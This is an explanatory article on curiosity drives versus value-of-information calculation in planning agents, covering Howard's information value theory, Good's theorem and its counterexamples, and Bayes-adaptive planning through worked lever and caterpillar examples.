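# Curiosity Drives and the Value of Information in Planning Agents

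## The question and the parts of a planning agent

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some result, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a chess program. Agents put a good deal of effort into finding things out, and they can have two different reasons for it. Finding out may be rewarding in itself, as it seems to be for a small child who opens every drawer in a strange kitchen. Or the agent may work out that knowing more will help it get something else, like a traveller who looks up the train times. Everyday speech mostly uses the word "curiosity" for the first reason. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a review of the neuroscience by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, does the same, describing curiosity as an intrinsic desire to explore the unknown.

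Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives an example in which the two reasons conflict in one person. He has sometimes read an extremely boring book because he badly wanted to do something and expected the book to help. Curiosity counted against the book throughout, since almost anything else would have interested him more. To an observer, he would have looked much like an enthusiast for the subject. The difference would show only if he dropped his project, because he would then stop reading, while the enthusiast would finish the chapter.

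A computer program that plans ahead might seek information only in the way Byrnes read that book, with no built-in curiosity. Whether a capable planner could manage this is disputed. A designer can leave curiosity out only if they trust the planner's calculation. Otherwise they have to build in a drive, and the agent will then also seek information that nobody needs it to have.

### Reward, value and a model of the world

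Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act, has the most exact vocabulary for this. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened to the agent. The reward function, R(s, a), gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent as computing its rewards internally, by comparing its own state with a goal it holds. On this view, the reward function is part of the agent's design. Evolution set it for animals and a programmer sets it for a program, and either can make it reward learning something new. An innate drive is a term that evolution or a designer puts into the reward function from the start. A curiosity reward is a term that rewards novelty, surprise, learning or information, regardless of how useful it is to the agent.

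Take a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. It earns 1 for each delivery and loses a little for each minute that passes. Standing in front of the lift earns it nothing, yet that is a good place to be, because deliveries usually follow. Value captures this. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards, so that a state can be low in reward and high in value, or the reverse. Murphy writes the same idea as a sum:

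V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and s₀ is the state it starts from. E is the average over all possible sequences of events, weighted by their probabilities. T is the last step that counts, and the number of steps up to it is the agent's horizon. A robot with five minutes left on its shift has a short horizon, so it should give little weight to benefits that would come tomorrow. The best policy maximizes V.

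The robot may also have a world model, which is its learned picture of how the hospital works, such as that the lift takes four minutes at noon and the east corridor fills with beds on Mondays. Many reinforcement-learning programs have no model and find a good policy by trial and error alone. A robot with a model can plan, which means predicting the rewards of different routes before it moves and taking the route with the highest predicted reward. An agent that works this way is called a planner. Because the robot learned its model from experience, the model has gaps wherever the robot has not been.

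Planning finds ways to reach goals but does not supply the goals. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned its own model of chess, Go and Atari games and planned with it. Byrnes writes that if its reward function always returned zero, the program would emit random outputs forever. Nobody in the dispute thinks that a planner can do without rewards altogether. The disagreement is over whether the reward function has to reward finding things out.

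Suppose the robot passes a door it has never opened. The door may lead to a short cut to the wards or to a linen cupboard. The corridor the robot already knows takes three minutes every time. Taking the known corridor is exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. Trying the door is exploration, which means choosing an action that looks worse now because of what it may reveal. The robot has to divide its time between the two, since trying every door would leave little time to deliver medicines and never trying one could mean taking a longer route for years.

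A designer who wants the robot to try the door now and then can give it a small reward for opening unfamiliar doors. Or the designer can leave the reward function alone and let the robot weigh how likely the short cut is, how many minutes it would save and how many trips remain. The robot would then be estimating the value of information, which is the rise in expected reward from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. Murphy's survey treats the two approaches separately. It presents the calculation as the optimal, Bayesian approach to the conflict between exploring and exploiting, and covers exploration bonuses under intrinsic motivation, in a section on agents that have no task reward to pursue.

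### Three things called curiosity

Arguments about whether AI systems will be curious often go wrong because the word has several meanings. Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, kept meeting people who argued that a capable AI must be curious like us, since nothing can learn without curiosity. His reply, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes three meanings. People value curiosity for its own sake, as part of what makes a life good. Curiosity is also a drive through which evolution produced useful behaviour in our ancestors. The third meaning is the behaviour of noticing something surprising, attending to it and investigating it until an explanation turns up.

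People usually have all three together, so they are easy to confuse. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky divide them further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence. A person feels an impulse to investigate, enjoys following it, and approves of the enjoyment. The same person may feel some kinship with a raccoon on seeing it fiddle with a sealed container in the rubbish. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that each of these reactions needs its own machinery in the brain, and that an agent could have the impulse without any of the others.

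Soares grants that a capable AI will probably need to attend to its own surprises and confusions, because it cannot otherwise gain the great deal of knowledge it needs to reach difficult targets. He denies that this need implies the drive or the caring. He compares it to survival, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it after a truck has flattened it, so a robot that is good at fetching coffee will avoid trucks. Fear of death could make it do this, but so could predicting that routes under trucks end without coffee and discarding them.

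The same substitution works for learning, at least in outline. A planner whose model has just failed to predict something has reason to expect its plans to fail in similar situations. If it wants its plans to succeed, that is reason enough to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposing argument a false dilemma between an agent that delights in discovery and one with no interest in finding anything out, because it leaves out an agent that investigates for the sake of something else. Byrnes's example of the boring book illustrates this third kind of agent.

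Byrnes also makes the argument with chess, imagining someone who insists that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen because losing the queen is so often disastrous. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, was rewarded only for the result of the game, yet it learned when to keep its queen and when to give it up. This shows that something can matter enormously to success without appearing in the reward function. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would learn to seek information as easily. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and a careless loss of the queen usually lost it the game within a few dozen moves. A fact about the world may become useful years after the agent learned it, or never, and an agent that did not look will not find out what it missed.

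In a long reply to Soares's post, the writer Gwern Branwen offers one explanation of why animals evolved a curiosity drive if calculation would be enough. He compares curiosity to play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because an adult cat's trained brain cannot be copied into its skull, and its genome cannot hold everything the adult knows. A robot cat would start with a copy of the trained network and would need only to adjust to its new body. Curiosity, he argues, is similarly useful only under certain conditions. The surroundings must hold enough novelty to be worth learning about, but not so much that nothing learned stays true. The animal must be able to use and remember what it learns, and must live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort, which fits with the young being more curious than the old. On this account the drive solves problems particular to animals, but it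 could also suit a machine with similar problems, such as one that starts from nothing and has only its own experience to learn from.

An evolved drive can also favour less useful explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while students who get the correct explanation, with its equations, are often bored, although the equations are far more useful. Human curiosity evolved long before anyone studied physics. A planner that estimated usefulness directly could in principle seek out the equations, but separating the three meanings doesn't settle whether it could estimate well enough. Soares does not claim that an AI will lack anything like a human drive, only that its need for curious behaviour doesn't prove it will have one. A commenter on his post worried that a superintelligent agent might plan its way to curious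 behaviour but must first become superintelligent somehow. Byrnes shares this worry and holds that a drive is needed early in training, even if not later.

### Why the brain comes into it

Byrnes bases his view of curiosity on a division of the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem produces useless outputs at first and learns from scratch, both by predicting sensory input and by reinforcement. The genome mostly fixes the Steering Subsystem, and one of its jobs is to send the reward signals that teach the Learning Subsystem what to want. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts where a human's rewards social standing, so broadly similar learning systems can produce very different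 behavior. Byrnes treats innate drives as the components of the reward function, and holds that all human desires, including those for justice and knowledge, grow out of them directly or indirectly. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, calls his account a remarkable synthesis, but it is far from generally accepted. Byrnes's own *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum among those who reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

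Byrnes writes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human abilities) built along these lines will have a slot in its source code for a reward function, and programmers can put whatever they like in it. He expects them to include curiosity because they will find that the program does not learn without it. He would prefer that the finished system not have it. If he were in a burning house, an AI that cared about him and was also very curious might feel torn between rescuing him and watching how people behave when they are on fire. His preferred AI would still think hard and look for information, and would do so because that would help him.

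### Three designs and two levers

A programmer has three main options for filling that slot. The first is a permanent curiosity reward, which adds a weighted bonus for novelty, surprise or information to the task reward. The second is to reward only the task and have the agent plan over its beliefs. The agent keeps a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be, and when it plans, it predicts how each action would change those probabilities as well as what reward the action would bring. Theorists call this Bayes-adaptive planning. The third, which Byrnes finds plausible, is a temporary curiosity reward. The agent trains with the bonus until it knows a good deal about the world and about itself, and then the programmer deletes the bonus and keeps the world model and habits the agent has learned.

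A toy problem helps keep these apart. Yudkowsky and Soares mention its standard form, in which an agent has a row of levers that pay out rewards and too little time to try them all. Two levers are enough here. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B is one of two kinds that look the same. With probability 0.3 it always pays 0.9, and with probability 0.7 it always pays 0.2. These two probabilities are the agent's prior, which it holds before any pull. Its belief state is the probabilities it holds at a given moment. After one pull of B, the agent is certain which kind it is.

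A is the better choice for a single pull, so pulling B counts as exploration. An agent that has only the task reward and plans over its beliefs considers how many pulls remain. On the last pull, it takes A, because anything it learned from B would come too late to change a choice. With a great many pulls left, it can pull B repeatedly if B turns out to be good, or return to A after one poor payment if B turns out to be bad.

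An agent with a permanent curiosity reward gets its bonus for the untried lever in either case. If the bonus is large enough, it will pull B even on the last turn, when the knowledge can't improve any later choice. This is a pure case of non-instrumental information-seeking. The agent whose bonus was temporary is harder to predict from the description alone. It has tried unfamiliar levers in many other rooms and has some idea how often they give a reward. On the last turn it should pull A if it kept that knowledge from training but not the habit of pulling whatever is new.

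## The value of information for a decision

Suppose the agent at the two levers has one pull left, and somebody offers to tell it which kind lever B is before it chooses. Under its prior, B's expected reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so without the offer it would pull A and get 0.6. With the offer, it pulls B and gets 0.9 if B is the good kind, which has probability 0.3, and otherwise pulls A as before. Its expected reward before hearing the answer is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. The answer is worth 0.69 − 0.6 = 0.09, so the agent should give up at most that much reward to get it.

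Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, put this subtraction into a general form in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal some uncertain quantity. The person deciding works out the best action for each thing the clairvoyant might reveal, averages the results using the prior, and subtracts what the best choice without help would bring. With s for the unknown state of the world and p(s) for its prior probability, this gives

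value of perfect information = Σ_s p(s) · max_a R(s, a) − max_a Σ_s p(s) · R(s, a)

where Σ_s means adding up over the possible states and max_a means taking the action with the highest result. The two terms use the same numbers and differ only in the order of the steps. In the first, the agent picks an action for each state separately. In the second, one action has to do for all of them.

### Tests that are sometimes wrong

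Clairvoyants don't exist, but Howard thought the calculation useful because no test can be worth more than certainty. A company can therefore reject a study that costs more than certainty would be worth, without asking how good the study would be. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers measure real ones.

The same method works for a source that is sometimes wrong, whether from random error or, in Howard's words, from "incompetence or mendacity". Suppose that instead of a clairvoyant there is a meter on lever B. It shows green for good and red for bad, and it is right 80% of the time whichever kind the lever is. If e stands for what the meter shows, the formula becomes

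value of imperfect information = Σ_e p(e) · max_a Σ_s p(s | e) · R(s, a) − max_a Σ_s p(s) · R(s, a)

where p(s | e) is the probability of the state once the agent has seen the reading. A green light comes up with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. After one, the chance that B is good rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.38, about 0.63, and B is then worth 0.642 on average, slightly more than A. After a red light B is worth only 0.27, so the agent stays with A. The whole plan is worth 0.38 × 0.642 + 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.616, so the meter adds 0.016.

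A meter that is right 80% of the time is worth less than a fifth of what certainty was worth. A meter that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, because B would be worth only 0.594 even after a green light, so the agent would pull A whatever the light showed. The break-even accuracy is about 76%. Below that, the meter still changes the agent's beliefs but can't change what it does.

Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost would add only 1/96 to that profit, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, although its range is just twice as wide. Howard explains that the company can do much more with the rival bid, since it can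 then win any contract it wants by bidding slightly lower. Knowing both adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, because the company can then take exactly the contracts that make a profit.

Howard looked at the individual cases behind these averages in a 1967 follow-up paper. Knowing its cost leaves the company worse off in 7 of 32 cases, makes no difference in 19, and helps in 6. For instance, a company that learns its cost is low will cut its bid, and if its rivals would have bid high anyway, it earns less than it would have with its original bid. The information is still worth having on average, even though it hurts slightly more often than it helps.

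### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information cannot have negative value on average. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this result on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, later published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

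The proof takes only a few lines. Let a* be the best action on present knowledge. Its expected reward now is the average of its expected rewards after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answers are:

Σ_s p(s) · R(s, a*) = Σ_e p(e) · Σ_s p(s | e) · R(s, a*)

An agent that waits for the answer can still choose a* every time. For each answer e, then, the best action it can choose does at least as well as a*:

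max_a Σ_s p(s | e) · R(s, a) ≥ Σ_s p(s | e) · R(s, a*)

Multiplying both sides by p(e) and summing over the answers shows that waiting is worth at least as much as choosing now. The two are equal only if a* remains a best choice after every possible answer. This is why the less reliable meter was worth zero rather than a negative amount.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government setting taxes. A government that can choose a different tax system for each of the fifty states can do at least as well in total as it could with one system for the whole country, because it could always choose the same system for every state.

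The guarantee holds only according to the agent's own probabilities. A particular meter reading may still mislead the agent, and if its prior is badly wrong, it may expect a gain that won't come. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that makes the agent more confident of something without making the agent certain of it.

The proof needs several assumptions. Getting the information must not itself reduce the agent's reward or change what its actions bring. The agent's choice must not give it evidence about the state of the world. The possible answers must be mutually exclusive, so that the agent knows which one it has received. The agent must rank its options by expected reward (or by expected utility, which adjusts the reward for how much each extra unit matters to the agent). It must also be sure that it will update its probabilities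 correctly and then take the action that looks best. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some matter much more than others for a machine.

### When it pays not to look

Cost is the most common reason not to gather information. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that a person should have every accountant in town check a tax return. An agent should subtract the cost of information from its value. Reading the 80% meter is worth only 0.016, so the agent shouldn't read it if doing so costs 0.02. An artificial planner always has such costs, because a robot spends battery and time on looking and a program spends computing time on working out what to look at. If the agent can learn about B only by pulling it, the cost is the reward it gives up by not pulling A, which it can recover only through later pulls.

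Gathering information can also change the situation. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He lights it to make sure it is dry, which uses it up.

Other people may cause the change. Suppose the owner of the levers cuts A's payment to 0.4 whenever he sees the agent examining B. Perfect information about B then leads to an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, against 0.6 for an agent that never looked. This matters for an artificial planner if the people or programs it works among can see what it looks up. The planner doesn't need a special dislike of information to avoid the loss. If its model includes the owner's reaction, it will predict the cut and leave B alone. Otherwise, it will examine B and get a lower expected reward.

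Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a stranger case, in which looking at evidence lowers your expected winnings even though nobody reacts to your looking. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put a dollar in that one. If you choose without evidence, you get the dollar. But suppose someone gives you a note that names one box as holding the dollar, and you are 90% confident that it is right. If you read the note, you will follow it, so your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. Good's calculation doesn't capture this because it treats each box as equally likely to hold the dollar, whichever one you pick, and so values the uninformed choice at only 50 cents. Such cases look contrived for people, but less so for a program, because anyone with a copy can run it in advance and see what it does.

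Skyrms found a related failure in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. In Newcomb's problem, a tester puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she has predicted that the agent will take that box alone and leave a thousand dollars that is in plain sight. An agent that follows the evidential theory takes only the closed box. It refuses a free look inside first, because it knows that after looking it would take both the box and the thousand dollars, whatever it saw, and taking both would be evidence that the box is empty. Whether this applies to a machine depends on which theory its designers use to compare actions.

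Schwarz also describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel unless a plot summary gave away the villain. Learning the villain's identity changes the reward itself. A planner rewarded only for pulling levers or delivering medicines can't have this problem, but one rewarded for surprise could, and it might turn down a summary to preserve the surprise.

Ahmed and Salow's most puzzling case is a clock face with no markings and a single hand that can point to any of sixty positions. You can see its position only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or for the same bet on even. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so you buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of your three possibilities are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens at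 every position, so looking always costs you 60 cents.

This depends on your being unable to tell exactly what you saw. If you knew that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53, the only position that produces that evidence. Ahmed and Salow argue that human perception could work this way. They don't need to show that it does, since their point is that Good's theorem is less obvious than it looks. A robot can avoid the problem by storing the exact reading from its camera and calculating how likely that reading was for each position of the hand. Even noisy readings are mutually exclusive, so the proof of Good's theorem applies.

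### Risk, and an agent that doesn't trust itself

The theorem still holds under ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra unit of reward matters less than the one before, because the proof also works with utilities in place of rewards. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different kind, arguing that a rational agent may care about how its possible rewards are spread out as well as about their average. In her theory, the agent starts from the worst result it might get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. An agent that squares the probability is cautious, because squaring makes a moderate probability count for much less.

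Such an agent can refuse a free and fairly reliable meter. Suppose the meter on lever B is right 90% of the time. An ordinary planner values the meter at 0.053. If the cautious agent uses the meter, it will get at least 0.2, and it has a 0.93 probability of getting 0.6 or more and a 0.27 probability of getting 0.9. It therefore values this plan at 0.2 + 0.93² × 0.4 + 0.27² × 0.3, or about 0.57, which is less than the certain 0.6 from pulling A without looking. After a green light, however, the agent would value B at 0.64 and pull it. It refuses the meter because it would now rather not make that choice.

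Critics answer that an agent like this would give something up to stay ignorant, and here it would give up about 0.03 to avoid a compulsory reading. Ahmed and Salow, who don't take a side, reply on its behalf that maximising expected utility has odd results too. An expected utility maximiser who values each extra dollar a little less than the last and always refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Buchak presents her theory as an account of instrumental rationality, or how to take the means to one's ends, so on her view the agent that refuses the meter is not making a mistake.

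Whether Buchak's objection to Good's theorem applies to an artificial planner depends mostly on how the planner is designed. Standard reinforcement learning defines the goal as the highest expected reward, and the objection does not apply to a planner with that goal. A designer who makes a planner risk-averse in Buchak's sense, perhaps to make a robot safer, should expect the planner to turn down some free tests.

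A more serious problem arises when the agent expects to misuse the answer. Skyrms gives the examples of a prisoner who believes that a worm in his brain will soon make him conclude the opposite of whatever the evidence shows, and a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly and then picks the worst option. In a milder case, the meter is right only 60% of the time and the agent follows the light anyway. It will average 0.542, which is 0.058 less than it would get by ignoring the meter.

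A planner that knows about this weakness should not look. One that mistakes the 60% meter for a perfect one will wrongly value it at 0.09. Real planners use learned models and approximate calculations, so this is the assumption they are most likely to break without noticing. How well they estimate the value of information is a separate question from whether the definition is right.

### Goals, options and stakes

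If B's good kind gave 0.55 instead of 0.9, A would be better than either kind of B. No answer about B could then change the agent's choice, so even a perfect, free clairvoyant would be worth nothing. Yet the agent would be as uncertain about B as before and would learn as much from the answer. Howard made this point against attempts to guide decisions with Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by probabilities alone. By Shannon's measure, losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

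The value of knowing about B also depends on the other options. If A's payment rises to 0.85, the value falls to 0.015, and if there is a third lever that always pays 0.95, it falls to zero. Multiplying every original payment by a hundred raises the value to 9. If the agent's goal is instead to pull whichever lever is nearer, the kind of lever B is no longer matters to it. A curiosity reward for learning about the unknown lever can stay the same in all these cases.

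In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) apply the same idea to everything an agent has learned so far. They define the value of that information as how much more reward the best possible agent could expect with it than with only its initial beliefs. By this measure, searching an empty part of a maze has positive value, because it leaves less of the maze to search. Watching television has no value if nothing on it can help the agent earn more reward.

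An agent that values information only in this way doesn't need to find out the answer. Ahmed and Salow argue that the safe advice behind Good's theorem is to make your action depend on the truth when you can do so without giving up any reward, and that learning the truth is just one way to do this. Suppose an engineer offers to connect a perfect meter to the levers, so that the machine pulls B when B is good and A when it isn't, and never tells the agent which it was. The agent's expected reward is 0.69, the same as if it had been told. Only a planner with a reward for learning would have a reason to prefer being told.

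## Bayes-adaptive planning and the exploration it produces

An agent can rarely ask a clairvoyant or read a meter, so it usually has to learn by acting, giving up reward to do so. Suppose the agent at the two levers has a thousand pulls and nobody to ask, and that it plans with only the model of the world it thinks most likely. In that model lever B yields 0.2, so the agent pulls A and gets 0.6, as predicted. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so the agent's beliefs and plan stay the same, and it pulls A all thousand times. It would do the same if it planned with B's average reward of 0.41 instead.

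This agent collects 600. Trying B once and then using the better lever would collect about 690 on average. The agent goes wrong because it compares "A every time" with "B every time" and never considers "B once, then whichever is better". Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the agent plans as though its present estimates were certain. It can still learn from evidence, and would switch at once if it saw somebody else pull B and get 0.9. Cozzolino and two colleagues suggested certainty equivalence as a shortcut in a 1965 MIT report, but warned that it might never discover a very good policy that had looked bad at the start. Duff and Barto quote this warning in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*.

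### Putting knowledge into the state

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the rules depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

An agent that doesn't know the rules can't solve such a process directly, but it can solve a larger one, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In the larger process a state has two parts, the physical situation s and the history h of everything the agent has observed so far. Two hospital robots in front of the same door are in different states if only one of them has ever opened it. The best plan satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

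V*(s, h) = max_a [ R(s, h, a) + γ Σ_{s′, r} P(s′, r | s, h, a) · V*(s′, h′) ]

V*(s, h) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from situation s after history h. R(s, h, a) is the immediate reward it expects from action a, averaged over all the worlds that are still possible and weighted by their probabilities given h. P(s′, r | s, h, a) is the probability, averaged in the same way, that the agent then receives reward r and ends up in situation s′. The new history h′ is h with a, r and s′ added. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of an immediate one. In a task with a fixed number of steps, γ can be 1, s includes the number of steps left, and V* is zero when none remain.

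Learning enters the equation only through h′. The agent will choose its next action knowing h′, so V*(s′, h′) is higher when h′ helps it choose well. The equation gives no reward for the change from h to h′. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) explains that the Bayesian approach values a reduction in uncertainty only for the future reward it may bring. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) likewise explains that a belief state in which the agent knows precisely how to collect reward has a high value without any added bonus for reaching it.

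The agent doesn't have to store its whole history, because its belief state contains everything in the history that affects its predictions. Suppose the robot counts quick and slow rides in the hospital lift, starting from a few imaginary rides that represent its prior, and the counts are now 6 and 2. It gives the next ride a 6/8 chance of being quick. Afterwards the counts will be either 7 and 2 or 6 and 3, so the robot can work out before it enters the lift what it will believe after either outcome. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) writes the Bellman equation with counts of this kind.

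Bayes-adaptive planning assumes that the unknown rules stay the same throughout the task, as *VariBAD* (2019) points out. If a lever could change from one kind to the other between pulls, the agent would need a more general model, in which the hidden facts can change.

### Why the planner tries lever B

The physical situation at the levers never changes, so the state is just what the agent knows about B and how many pulls remain. We can therefore solve the equation by hand, working backwards from the last pull.

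With one pull left and B untried, A is worth 0.6 and B 0.41. With two left, the agent can pull A twice for 1.2, or it can pull B, expecting 0.41, and use what it learns to choose the last pull. That last pull is then worth 0.69, as it was with the clairvoyant, for a total of 1.10. Each further pull adds 0.6 to the first plan and 0.69 to the second.

| Pulls left | A every time | B once, then the better lever |
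|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.62 |

With N pulls, trying B first is worth 0.41 + 0.69(N − 1), and never trying it is worth 0.6N. The difference is 0.09N − 0.28, so the planner explores only when it has at least four pulls. It gives up 0.19 in expected reward on the first pull and gains 0.09 on each later one. It tries B immediately because each pull of delay would reduce its expected total by 0.09.

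The reward function in this calculation contains only the levers' payments, with no term for novelty, surprise or information. An observer might call the agent curious when it leaves a reliable lever for an unknown one. With three pulls left, however, it would not try B and would never find out what kind of lever B was.

That also means a Bayes-optimal agent can end up with the worse lever. With three pulls, there is a 30% chance that B was the good kind and the agent missed it. Lidayan and colleagues make the general point that such an agent explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward, so it doesn't always learn enough to find the best policy for the world it is in.

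The threshold of four pulls depends on the prior. If p is the probability that B is the good kind, the first pull of B gives up 0.4 − 0.7p in expected reward and each later pull gains 0.3p, so exploring is worthwhile when the number of pulls N is greater than 4/(3p) − 4/3. With p at 0.5, two pulls are enough. With p at 0.1 the agent needs 13, and with p at 0.01 it needs 133. If p is zero, it will never try B, however many pulls it has. A planner with a badly wrong prior can therefore leave a good lever alone for a long time, or forever.

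The threshold also depends on how much A pays. If A pays 0.85 instead of 0.6, the agent needs at least 31 pulls left for trying B to be worthwhile, because it gives up more expected payment on the first pull of B and the good kind of B pays only slightly more than A. Multiplying all the payments by a hundred doesn't change the threshold, since the expected loss and gain grow by the same factor.

A discount factor works like a horizon. If the pulls never end, the agent tries B when the discount factor γ is above about 0.68. With p at 0.01, it does so only when γ is above 0.992, so even 0.99 is too low.

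In some problems, looking ahead makes no difference. If p were above 4/7, B would have the higher average payment, and an agent that cared only about the next pull would try it anyway. Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, studied two levers that pay at random, where the pair of winning probabilities is one of two possible pairs. He worked out exactly when it is best to consider only the next pull.

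A single pull of a real lever seldom reveals everything about it. In Duff and Barto's example, a person has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. Suppose one coin is known to land heads 55% of the time and the other is new, with every bias equally likely. The new coin has a 50% chance of heads on its first flip. The chance of heads on its next flip rises to 2/3 if the first lands heads and falls to 1/3 if it lands tails. With two flips left, the known coin gives 1.10 heads on average. Flipping the new coin and then choosing the better coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108, so the planner tries the new coin. With many flips left, one tail wouldn't make it give up on the new coin. It would keep testing until the expected benefit of learning more no longer outweighed the heads it expected to lose by not flipping the known coin.

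### The caterpillar

Lidayan and colleagues use a problem in which the agent also has to travel to get information. A butterfly usually lays her eggs on the best food plant in the area, but one time in ten there is a better one nearby. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where every bite gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a bush gives a reward of −5. With probability 0.1, every bite of the bush gives 150, and otherwise every bite gives nothing. The caterpillar has to take a bite to find out which. The discount factor is 0.95.

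Eating the weed forever is worth 21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420. The other plan is to try the bush, stay if there is food, and otherwise go back to the weed for good. The appendix of the paper works it out:

- If the bush has food, eating there forever is worth 150 / 0.05 = 3,000.
- If it has none, the caterpillar gets nothing for its bite, crawls back and eats the weed, which is worth −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374.
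- At the bush, before the first bite, the average is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374, or about 637.
- From the weed, the caterpillar must first pay 5 and wait one step, so the plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600.

The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore checks the bush, even though it has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A less patient caterpillar, with a discount factor of 0.8, would stay, because staying would be worth 105 and checking about 100.5.

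A caterpillar that plans by certainty equivalence stays on the weed even when its prior is correct. It values staying at 420, moving to the bush for good at 280, and going back and forth at −100. If the wind blew it onto the bush, it would leave without taking a bite, because it would value a bite there at 389 (the appendix prints 369, but the terms add up to 389) and going straight back to the weed at 394. The correct value of the bite is 637. All of the difference comes from the case where the bush has food. The caterpillar assumes that it would go back to the weed even after a bite worth 150, because that is its current plan.

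The paper then splits the value of a state into two parts:

V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [ V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀) ]

Here h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The first term is the value of opportunity, which is what the physical situation would be worth to an optimal agent with only its initial beliefs. The bracketed term is the value of the information gathered since.

When the caterpillar hatches, its whole value of 600 is opportunity. Suppose it learns, while still on the weed, that the bush has food. Its value rises to −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. If it learns instead that the bush is empty, its value falls to 420 and the information is worth −180. This is negative even though the news saves the caterpillar a wasted journey, because the definition compares its prospects now with its prospects when the bush might still have had food. Averaged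 over the two possible answers, the information is worth about 62, and by Good's theorem such an average is never negative.

The value of opportunity includes the chance to explore later. Under its initial beliefs, the caterpillar has a higher value at the bush (637) than on the weed (600) because at the bush it can learn about the food with its next bite. So the split separates what the agent has learned from where it is, not exploring from exploiting. Lidayan and colleagues use the split mainly to explain what different reward bonuses do.

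### Rules that look less far ahead

Solving the equation exactly takes too much computation in all but small problems, so designers often use simpler rules. Wang and colleagues call most of these rules myopic because they don't account for how an action will change the agent's later beliefs.

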